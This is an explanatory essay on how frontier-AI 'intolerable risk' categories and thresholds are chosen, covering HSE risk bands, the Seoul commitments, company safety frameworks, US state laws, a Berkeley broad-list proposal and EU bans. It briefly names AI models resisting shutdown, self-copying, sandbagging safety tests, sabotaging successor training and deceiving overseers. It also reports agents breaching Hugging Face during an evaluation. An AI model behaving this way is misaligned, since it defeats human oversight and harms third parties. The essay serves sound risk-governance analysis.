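# Intolerable-risk categories for frontier AI: how they are chosen, and why societies choose differently

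## What "intolerable risk" means and where the phrase comes from

In AI governance, an intolerable risk is one that its assessor thinks nobody should take unless someone first reduces it. The term is mostly used about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The companies that build these models, and some of the governments that regulate them, publish lists of harms that they say must not happen. Most lists include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The lists differ on other harms, and two lists that name the same harm may still differ on how much of it is intolerable.

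The phrase "intolerable risk" became established in AI policy in May 2024, when 16 companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The idea is older and comes from the regulation of dangerous industries and the law against certain weapons, two traditions that do not fully agree.

### Three bands of risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes risk from hazard in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It defines a hazard as the potential for harm in a thing, and a risk as the chance that the harm reaches someone or something people value. A deadly virus in a laboratory freezer is always a hazard, but the risk it poses depends on the locks, the staff and who might want to steal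 it.

HSE sorts risks into three bands. It first published the scheme in 1988, for nuclear power stations, and later extended it to other hazards at work. HSE still uses the scheme and reports that the principles behind it have not changed.

The bottom band covers broadly acceptable risks, which people regard as trivial in daily life and for which the regulator rarely asks for further measures. The middle band covers tolerable risks, which HSE distinguishes from acceptable ones. People put up with them because the activity brings something they want, such as jobs or electricity, and because they trust that somebody is controlling the risk properly. An operator in this band has to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the benefit it brings. The top band covers risks that HSE calls unacceptable. HSE's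 *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on chemical sites, calls them intolerable. An operator cannot use benefits to justify a risk in this band. It must reduce the risk, almost regardless of cost, or stop the activity, unless there are exceptional reasons to carry on.

In 2001, British rules set a maximum exposure limit for hazardous chemicals that had serious health effects and no identifiable safe dose. HSE treated exposure above the limit as intolerable. Below it, employers still had to reduce exposure as far as they reasonably could.

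HSE objects to relying on cost-benefit reasoning alone because a large enough benefit would then justify any risk to anybody. The top band rests instead on the premise that every person has a right to some level of protection. A risk can fall in this band because harm is too likely for the people exposed, or because the consequences are too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood".

Frontier AI mostly raises the problem in the second form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), points out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite and the likelihood stops making any difference. The paper's remedy is the "as low as reasonably practicable" test, which probably helps less than it seems to. In HSE's scheme that test governs the middle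 band, so anyone who applies it has already decided that the risk is not in the top one.

HSE wrote that the boundaries of its risk bands, including the top one, come from deliberation and negotiation and reflect the values of those involved, not science alone. It said that standards shift, that "what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another", and that a country at war may tolerate risks it would refuse in peacetime.

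Arms control has a stricter version of the idea. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the thresholds and red lines of AI policy partly to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks must be prohibited rather than managed. A chemical plant may keep operating if its operator reduces the risk enough, but a state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention may not keep even a small, well-guarded arsenal.

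### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first summit at Bletchley Park in England. On the opening day 16 companies, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. In February 2025 MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported four more signatories: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China.

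Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. According to AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework has to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

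This promise is conditional in the same way as HSE's top band. It depends on the risk left over after safeguards, so a dangerous capability does not by itself oblige anyone to stop. The companies also did not name any kind of severe risk in the Commitments, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, that every framework must cover. Reactions the UK government published alongside the announcement suggest that people had different harms in mind. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, gave misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop as examples of the most pressing concerns. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, a non-profit that works on the safety of frontier models, welcomed "red lines" beyond which development would endanger public safety. These are press quotes, not policies, but both are compatible with what the companies signed.

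Governments were more specific about the harms but vaguer about the limit. On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from models able to help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and from models able or inclined to evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The ministers used the word "severe" throughout and did not call any risk intolerable.

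The countries included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China joined the discussions in Seoul, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai, though, had signed the companies' text a day earlier.

The shared thresholds were not ready on schedule. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brought together experts from AI companies, nuclear power and aviation to discuss them. Some participants thought frontier AI was too new and had too many uses for the kind of precise limits that nuclear regulators set. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The organisers' account, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier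 AI*, ends with open questions, including how to build consensus and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that the summit's official programme included no follow-up on the companies' Seoul promises. They judged the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide.

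Diplomacy has continued since then. In November 2026, governments agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. A month later, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) was still urging Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and warned that Britain would need the support of the United States and China.

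### Which harms, and how much of each

Anyone who calls a risk intolerable has chosen both a category and a threshold, though people often conflate the two choices. The category is the kind or source of harm that goes on the list. The threshold is the point within that category at which the risk counts as intolerable or triggers a duty.

Few people would object to treating help with a biological weapon as an intolerable risk, but somebody has to decide how much help is too much. A biology textbook gives a would-be attacker some help, and so does any model that can explain how viruses spread, so the category alone rules out either far too much or nothing in particular. The ministers in Seoul wrote of a capability to "meaningfully assist" with developing, producing, acquiring or using such a weapon. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model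 Forum, gives the narrower example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A model that cannot do that but can help a group spread an agent it already has might cross the ministers' threshold and stay well short of the Forum's, although both lists include biological weapons.

A list can also have categories but hardly any thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, describes a developer that refuses to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but doesn't define the term. The reviewers accepted, however, that the developer's lists of dangerous capabilities imply some limit.

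Thresholds differ in what they measure:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. Regulators can check it early and easily, but it is a very rough guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.
- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving the pathogen instructions above, and it stands in for the risk itself.
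- A risk threshold states the limit directly, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. It might say, for instance, that releasing a model must not raise the chance of an attack of a given size by more than a given amount.

The Frontier Model Forum adds a newer, outcome-based type. A developer names outcomes it will not accept, works out scenarios that would lead to them, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

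Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled kind but, for now, the hardest to use, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that frontier AI companies do mostly use capability thresholds, unlike older industries that state likelihood and severity explicitly.

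The weakness of this approach is that a capability is closer to a hazard than to a risk. How much harm it leads to also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Two countries could therefore agree on what a model can do and how much harm they will tolerate, and still disagree about whether it is too dangerous to release.

### Neighbouring terms

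Writers often replace "intolerable" with other words. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, for example, uses "red lines" in its title, although the ministers had promised thresholds for "severe" risk and had drawn no red lines. These substitutions matter because some of the words now carry legal consequences.

| Term | Where it appears | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
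| Intolerable risk | The Seoul commitments and the company frameworks that followed | Safeguards first, then a halt to development or release if they fall short |
| Unacceptable risk | The usual name for the top tier of the EU AI Act | A ban on particular uses, such as social scoring |
| Systemic risk | The EU AI Act, for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models | Duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
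| Catastrophic risk | US state laws and many company frameworks, for risk of mass casualties or very large damage; definitions differ | In state law, mainly duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents; in company policy, stronger safeguards or a halt |
| Red line | Arms control, diplomacy and public campaigns | In the strict sense, a prohibition that holds whatever the benefits of crossing it |

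"Systemic" is the term most likely to mislead. It sounds graver than "unacceptable", but a company may sell a model with systemic risk in the EU as long as it meets the extra duties. The EU's bans apply to uses such as social scoring, even if the model is old and weak, and they don't cover a model merely because it is powerful.

"Red line" is also ambiguous about whether safeguards can make crossing the line acceptable. When Barnes applied the term to the Seoul commitments, she meant the point at which development becomes too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". A line that a company may cross if it has good safeguards is intolerable risk in HSE's sense. It is considerably weaker than the ban on biological weapons, and a government that asks for red lines may mean either.

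The Seoul signatories did not decide which risks belong on the list, and there are now four main views. Most frontier developers favour a short list of catastrophic risks. Others, among them researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want a broad list that also includes violations of rights and societal harms, such as mass discrimination, which build up across many people or institutions rather than occurring in one event. A third view is that each state should draw up its own list according to its own priorities. The fourth is that a few red lines should bind every country as a common international minimum, to which each could add its own.

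## A short list of catastrophic risks: the developers' view

Most frontier developers want their safety frameworks to cover only a few risks. They accept that AI can do other kinds of harm. But a framework may require a company to withhold a model or even stop training it, and developers think such drastic steps make sense only for harms that would be enormous and hard to undo.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the fullest statement of this view in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The paper describes the practice of the Forum's members, which were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many developers already have general policies for a wide range of AI risks. Such policies can rely on a company noticing and correcting a problem after release, but some harms may come with too little warning for that. The Forum therefore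 presents frontier AI frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for the worst risks.

The biological knowledge that lets a model speed up drug discovery can also help someone develop a weapon, so safeguards against weapons development may hinder drug discovery. The Forum wants companies to sort risks by severity and put effort into each in proportion. On this reasoning, a long list would restrict more of the uses people want from AI and leave less attention for each risk.

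### Four features of a listed risk

The Forum considers frameworks most valuable for risks that share four features. One is heightened marginal risk, meaning that the model adds to the danger people already face from existing tools. A model would meet this test if it let someone with little training build a chemical weapon, which used to take the resources of a state. It would not meet the test by repeating information about nerve gas that a search engine finds in a minute.

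Another criterion is severity and scale. A cyberattack that shuts down several essential services at once is large enough to qualify, but a chatbot helping a fraudster empty one pensioner's bank account is not. The same fraud repeated a million times could do as much damage as the cyberattack, but the Forum doesn't explain whether developers should add up small harms.

The risk also has to be credible, meaning that someone can trace a path, even an unlikely one, from the model to extreme harm. No small group has ever started a pandemic on purpose, but biologists can describe the steps it would have to take, so the risk counts. A prediction that a model will somehow destroy civilisation doesn't count unless it explains how. The Forum admits that developers have little evidence for drawing this line. Older industries can study their past accidents, whereas AI developers have to prepare for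 capabilities that don't exist yet without becoming too speculative.

The last feature is velocity and irreversibility. Nobody can recall a contagious virus after its release, whereas recruitment software that unfairly rejects women does its harm over months or years, and a regulator who discovers the bias can order the employer to stop using it. This feature keeps most societal harms off the list, but a slow harm can still qualify if it is permanent, because the Forum's wording is "instantaneous or potentially irreversible". Someone who believes that years of AI-driven manipulation could damage a democracy beyond repair can therefore accept all four features and still want manipulation on the list.

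### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies similar ideas to individual capabilities. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, and tests for it whenever it releases a model that the framework covers, if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
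- Severe: the harm would reach the level OpenAI has set, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that little skill, using the tools that existed before frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or it would become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

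Four of OpenAI's five criteria correspond closely to the Forum's features. The fifth, measurability, has already changed what is on the list. Three capabilities met all five criteria in 2025: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including work on the system's own abilities). OpenAI put five more in its Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. One is help with nuclear and radiological weapons. A nuclear explosion would clearly be severe enough, but much of the necessary knowledge is secret, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The other four concern the model's own conduct: acting for long periods without human direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, deliberately underperforming in safety tests,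 and undermining the safeguards around it.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each tracked category. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

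In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework because its model Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. She put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Listing a capability can evidently require a lot of extra compute, which helps explain why developers are selective about what they list.

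### Working back from a catastrophe

Developers can't work out what to test from a category such as biological weapons alone, so they use threat modelling, a technique they took from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it. They can also start with what a model can do and ask where that might lead. The Frontier Model Forum finds that good threat modelling usually combines the two approaches.

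To assess the risk of a biological attack, analysts first decide who the attacker is. Meta's framework, one of twelve that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares, distinguishes small groups with low or moderate skills, who might acquire a known weapon, from skilled groups with extensive resources, who might develop a new one. Analysts then work out what the attacker would have to do. OpenAI divides the attack into five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the biological agent.

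Next they look for the stage at which such an attacker would probably fail today. A novice may find written instructions easily but still get stuck when an experiment goes wrong, which would explain why OpenAI's tests cover laboratory troubleshooting. The capability that matters is the one that would get the attacker past that stage. A model therefore reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help they could not have got otherwise.

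Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a different threshold because it considers a different attacker, a well-funded team that wants to create a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. This team already has trained scientists but lacks expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, so the threshold is a model that can replace one of those specialists. Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that it revised this threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely.

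In some scenarios the model itself is the attacker. Anthropic describes an organisation, most likely an AI company, that relies heavily on an AI system and gives it access to sensitive assets. If the system can act on its own and hide what it is doing, it might tamper with the training of its successor, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. Even if this did no serious harm at the time, it would make a later catastrophe more likely. The danger depends on how people use the system as well as on what it can do, so Anthropic refers to a "capability or usage threshold".

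Analysts support their scenarios with forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies. Some risks have more evidence behind them than others. Chemical weapons and large cyberattacks have a long record, but in 2025 the Forum described the risks from autonomous AI as entirely novel, with no established way to assess them. There has since been at least one real case. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the breach in the title of Constantin's report.

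### What the lists contain

The table below shows seven developers' risk categories. The rows for Google DeepMind, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon follow METR's December 2025 comparison. Meta's row combines that comparison with the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade the safety practices of nine companies. OpenAI has two rows because its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) contains a second list, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under Californian and EU rules. When it announced the May document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

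| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy, loss of control and AI research | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | No separate threshold | Sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains, including AI | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical | Yes | AI self-improvement | None |
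| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Misalignment; automated machine-learning research | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta | Chemical and biological | Yes | Loss of control, by mid-2026 | None |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | None |
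| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research | None |

The Forum sees a consensus emerging around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The developers' frameworks match this only roughly. Those of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI leave nuclear and radiological weapons out of their main categories, and Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version covered. The cyber omission is surprising because, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as those that threaten human existence or destabilise global systems, and may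 think that cyberattacks fall short of that.

The autonomy column combines loss of control, which is a kind of harm, with automated AI research, which may do no harm in itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they list automated research because it could bring on all the other dangers faster than people can prepare for them.

Not every company's framework focuses on catastrophic risks. According to METR's comparison, Nvidia lists persuasion and unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

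Several large developers publish no list. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until early June 2026, found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) and Mistral had both promised in Seoul to publish a framework. The institute attributes the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, and criticises the companies for deferring to government guidance instead of developing their own strategy.

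### Three state laws

American states have written the short list into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. As METR quotes it, the law asks each developer to describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a single incident could kill or seriously injure many people, or destroy a great deal of property, and if the model does one of the following:

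- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight;
- does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 exempts information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is close to the Forum's requirement that a model add to the existing danger.

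New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The legislators are again concerned with mass-casualty weapons and dangerous conduct by models that no human is supervising. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

The legal list and the company lists mostly overlap, but they differ in places. Most company frameworks treat a human hacker using a model to attack a power grid as a central concern, but California's clause on cyberattacks covers only a model that acts without meaningful oversight. California's list of events also omits automated AI research, which several companies track.

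Some developers have responded by separating their legal duties from their own judgement. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI's compliance document covers both California and the EU. It includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's own framework leaves out, because the EU's Code of Practice lists it as a systemic risk.

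### The claim that everyone recognises these risks

The Frontier Model Forum also defends the short list by arguing that its risks are "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions". International laws and norms already exist for some of them. The Forum argues that other AI risks may lack this common ground because cultural factors might shape how people perceive them. If the Forum is right, a company in San Francisco can apply one short list worldwide without imposing American values, whereas a list that included, say, offensive speech would need a different version for each country.

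The claim is most convincing for weapons. Many states have joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and the ministers from 27 countries who met in Seoul named both. They also named models that evade human oversight, but no comparable treaty covers loss of control. The Forum cites no comparison of countries to support its claim, and all the members whose frameworks it surveyed were American companies.

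Even if the claim is correct, it applies only to the categories. The Forum itself treats the acceptable level of risk as a question of social values that developers cannot settle alone, and it calls for public debate on that question.

The Forum then argues that these risks suit the methods of safety engineering, such as technical risk assessments and defined thresholds, because they are so widely recognised. This step is weaker, because people can agree that a harm would be terrible without being able to measure how close a model is to causing it. Few risks are more widely recognised than nuclear weapons, for example, yet OpenAI took them off its main list because it could not study them properly.

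### Listing what developers can test

The treatment of nuclear weapons also supports an important objection to the short list, that developers favour the risks they know how to test. OpenAI explicitly makes measurability one of its criteria. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". OpenAI includes manipulation in its compliance document but describes its approach as exploratory, and has not defined levels of danger for manipulation as it has for weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies tend to concentrate on predefined categories, and that most make almost no commitment to finding risks they don't already know about.

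Ease of testing can't fully explain these lists. Most include loss of control or something close to it, although developers are still working out how to assess it, and OpenAI created its Research Categories partly to develop tests for risks that it cannot yet measure. Measurement still matters, because a threshold that nobody can measure will probably never stop a release, and including it may only make a framework look stronger than it is. Harms that a laboratory test would miss can be just as serious, but they need a different tool.

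Developers reply that they deal with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, studies bias and emotional well-being, and investigates influence operations. It believes many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and it supports state legislation on tracing the origin of AI content. Some of these measures probably work better than a test before release would. For example, a network of fake accounts becomes visible only when somebody starts using it.

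This is a fair answer to the charge that developers ignore everyday harms, but the other policies are not a substitute for a framework. In a framework, a company states in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A usage policy, by contrast, mainly governs what customers may do. If a model turned out to discriminate on a large scale, its developer might retrain it or ban certain uses, but in most cases no published threshold would require the company to withdraw it.

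How much this difference matters depends on whether companies would hold back a model that crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic now commits only to what it will do regardless of its competitors, and sets out separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic will still maintain certain protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But the argument for a short list assumes that frameworks impose measures too drastic for ordinary harms. This reason for leaving other harms out is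 weaker when a framework does less to bind a company to stop.

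## A broad list that includes rights and societal harms

Other researchers, along with many European legislators, want the list to include rights violations that kill nobody and harms that build up over years. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have argued for such a list, and the European Union has put parts of one into law. But when the EU wrote duties for developers based on this idea, its drafters removed discrimination from the risks that every developer must assess. The dispute that followed raised most of the arguments for and against a broad list.

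### The Berkeley definition

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for companies and governments that had to work out thresholds after the Seoul summit. The paper calls a risk intolerable if it could severely harm public safety or human rights, cause severe inequality or economic loss, or bring about "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, system failure, an unintended chain of events, or several failures that happen together or set one another off.

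Unlike OpenAI's criteria, this definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage and no test of how quickly harm occurs. The paper says thresholds should account for small harms that compound. This answers a question the Frontier Model Forum left open: whether a petty fraud repeated a million times belongs on the list.

"Unwelcome" is the least precise word in the definition. If AI companions made young people less interested in marriage, some parents would be horrified and others wouldn't mind, and the definition gives no way to decide between them. The paper proposes no threshold for a change in values as such.

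They chose eight risk categories:

- CBRN weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception, including a model that misleads the people testing it
- toxicity, which covers hateful or violent content, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption, such as sudden mass unemployment

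This list is broad because it includes toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which few developers' frameworks contain. The authors say that the categories overlap and that the list is incomplete. For instance, they left out environmental damage, though they insist that nobody should dismiss it.

### Three of the proposed thresholds

For CBRN weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful than existing sources to someone seeking information, planning help or practical support for using such a weapon. Existing sources include internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. A substantial improvement must be more than barely detectable in testing. The authors give a 10% gain on a single measure, such as accuracy, as an example of a detectable but minor improvement. They set the limit at substantial help, below severe help, to leave a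 margin for errors in testing.

They also warn against comparing a new model only with models already on the market. Each release would then raise the baseline for the next, and the danger could keep growing without any one model appearing to add much.

A model crosses the threshold for discrimination when its bias in tests exceeds "acceptable industry standards for fairness metrics" and results in a substantial disparity between groups, either in outcomes or in how well the model works. The authors also call for regular audits that compare outcomes for different groups over time, because the effects may compound. As a rough guide, they take a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 to usually indicate little disparity. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. The ratio is 0.75, which is low enough for auditors to investigate. If the model approved 50% of the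 second group, the ratio would be 0.83, which is within the range.

A system crosses the threshold for socioeconomic disruption if it can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigations, such as distributed ownership or a basic income, leaving large groups impoverished "with no means to subsist". This depends on government policy as much as on the model, so the same system could be intolerable in a country with no unemployment benefits and tolerable in one that pays everyone a basic income.

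Crossing a threshold would not always stop a release. The authors would let a threshold halt development or deployment if testers can measure the capability well, as they may be able to for weapons. For harms such as misinformation, the authors expect developers and regulators to restrict some uses of the model or require safeguards. Because the measures could differ by category, this partly answers the developers' argument that a framework's measures are too drastic for ordinary harms. It is also compatible with the Seoul commitments, provided the restrictions reduce the risk in practice.

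### Why the authors widened their list

The first version of the Berkeley paper, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. Raman and colleagues held a roundtable that month and a workshop in December, with participants from companies, universities, civil society and government. They say the workshop, written feedback and the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice changed their minds.

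They came to think that the most probable harms would accumulate as AI spread through critical fields such as healthcare and lending. One unfair loan decision is a small event, but if many banks adopt the same model, the same people may lose access to credit everywhere, and existing inequalities will grow. A list limited to catastrophic capabilities would leave out such harms, and the authors feared that it would also let companies avoid responsibility for slow damage to democratic norms.

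The same five authors returned to the subject in June. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that bias and discrimination keep appearing in real AI systems even though people have discussed and recorded them for years. A well-known harm may therefore still need a formal limit.

The February paper also criticized developers for concentrating on capabilities that were "at times futuristic" and neglecting the hazards of models already in use. That criticism is less convincing now that OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the dangers that the short list anticipated need attention too. The argument about accumulated harm still holds, because it doesn't depend on catastrophic risks being remote.

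### One fault, several risks

Countries, industries and academic disciplines all classify AI risks differently, and the authors first tried to merge the existing schemes into one. They eventually abandoned "the search for an elusive universal taxonomy". They still think a standard classification would make companies' reports easier to compare, but they came to believe that the differences between schemes are informative, because each scheme reflects what its makers care about.

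To explain this, they borrowed three terms that Christian von Scheve, Markus Lange and others had developed in sociology. A risk object is the source of a risk, such as a model's capability or a fault in it. An object at risk is something of value that could be harmed, such as a life, a building or a reputation. A risk actor is the party that judges the risk. Two actors can agree completely about the source and still disagree about the risk, because they want to protect different things.

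Raman and colleagues apply the terms to hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. The same fault in the same model can raise different concerns for different people. A developer may see it as a threat to the product's reputation and adoption. For someone who uses the model every day, the danger may be a habit of relying on its answers without checking them. A news organisation may worry that the public could lose trust in institutions if false information spreads widely.

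Each party would probably choose a different threshold too. A developer might accept one false answer in a thousand if customers keep paying. A news organisation might point out that, at that rate, a model answering a billion questions a day would give a million false answers.

Von Scheve and Lange add that people who make a decision tend to see its possible harms as risks they are taking, while those who have to live with the decision see them as dangers. A company that sets its own thresholds is in the first group. The Berkeley authors therefore want governments, affected communities and outside experts to help set thresholds, and they cite a survey in which most experts agreed that third parties should set them.

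They conclude that policy frameworks should "apply their societal and cultural perspectives toward defining intolerable risk categories". HSE made a similar point about industrial risk in 2001. The Berkeley authors give two examples of how countries might differ. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one. A system that works worse for one ethnic group might cause deep resentment in a country with a history of mistreating that group, but less elsewhere.

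These examples support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Both concern how much harm a society can bear, so they are reasons for countries to choose different thresholds within the same categories. The hallucination example doesn't depend on differences between countries, since the developer, the user and the news organisation could all be in the same one. It is a good argument for consulting several parties within a society before settling on a list, but the paper offers little evidence on whether whole societies would choose different categories.

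### What the EU bans outright

European law deals with AI harms to rights mainly through the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act and the Act's duties on systemic risk.

The original bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again in ways likely to cause significant harm;
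- social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
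- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

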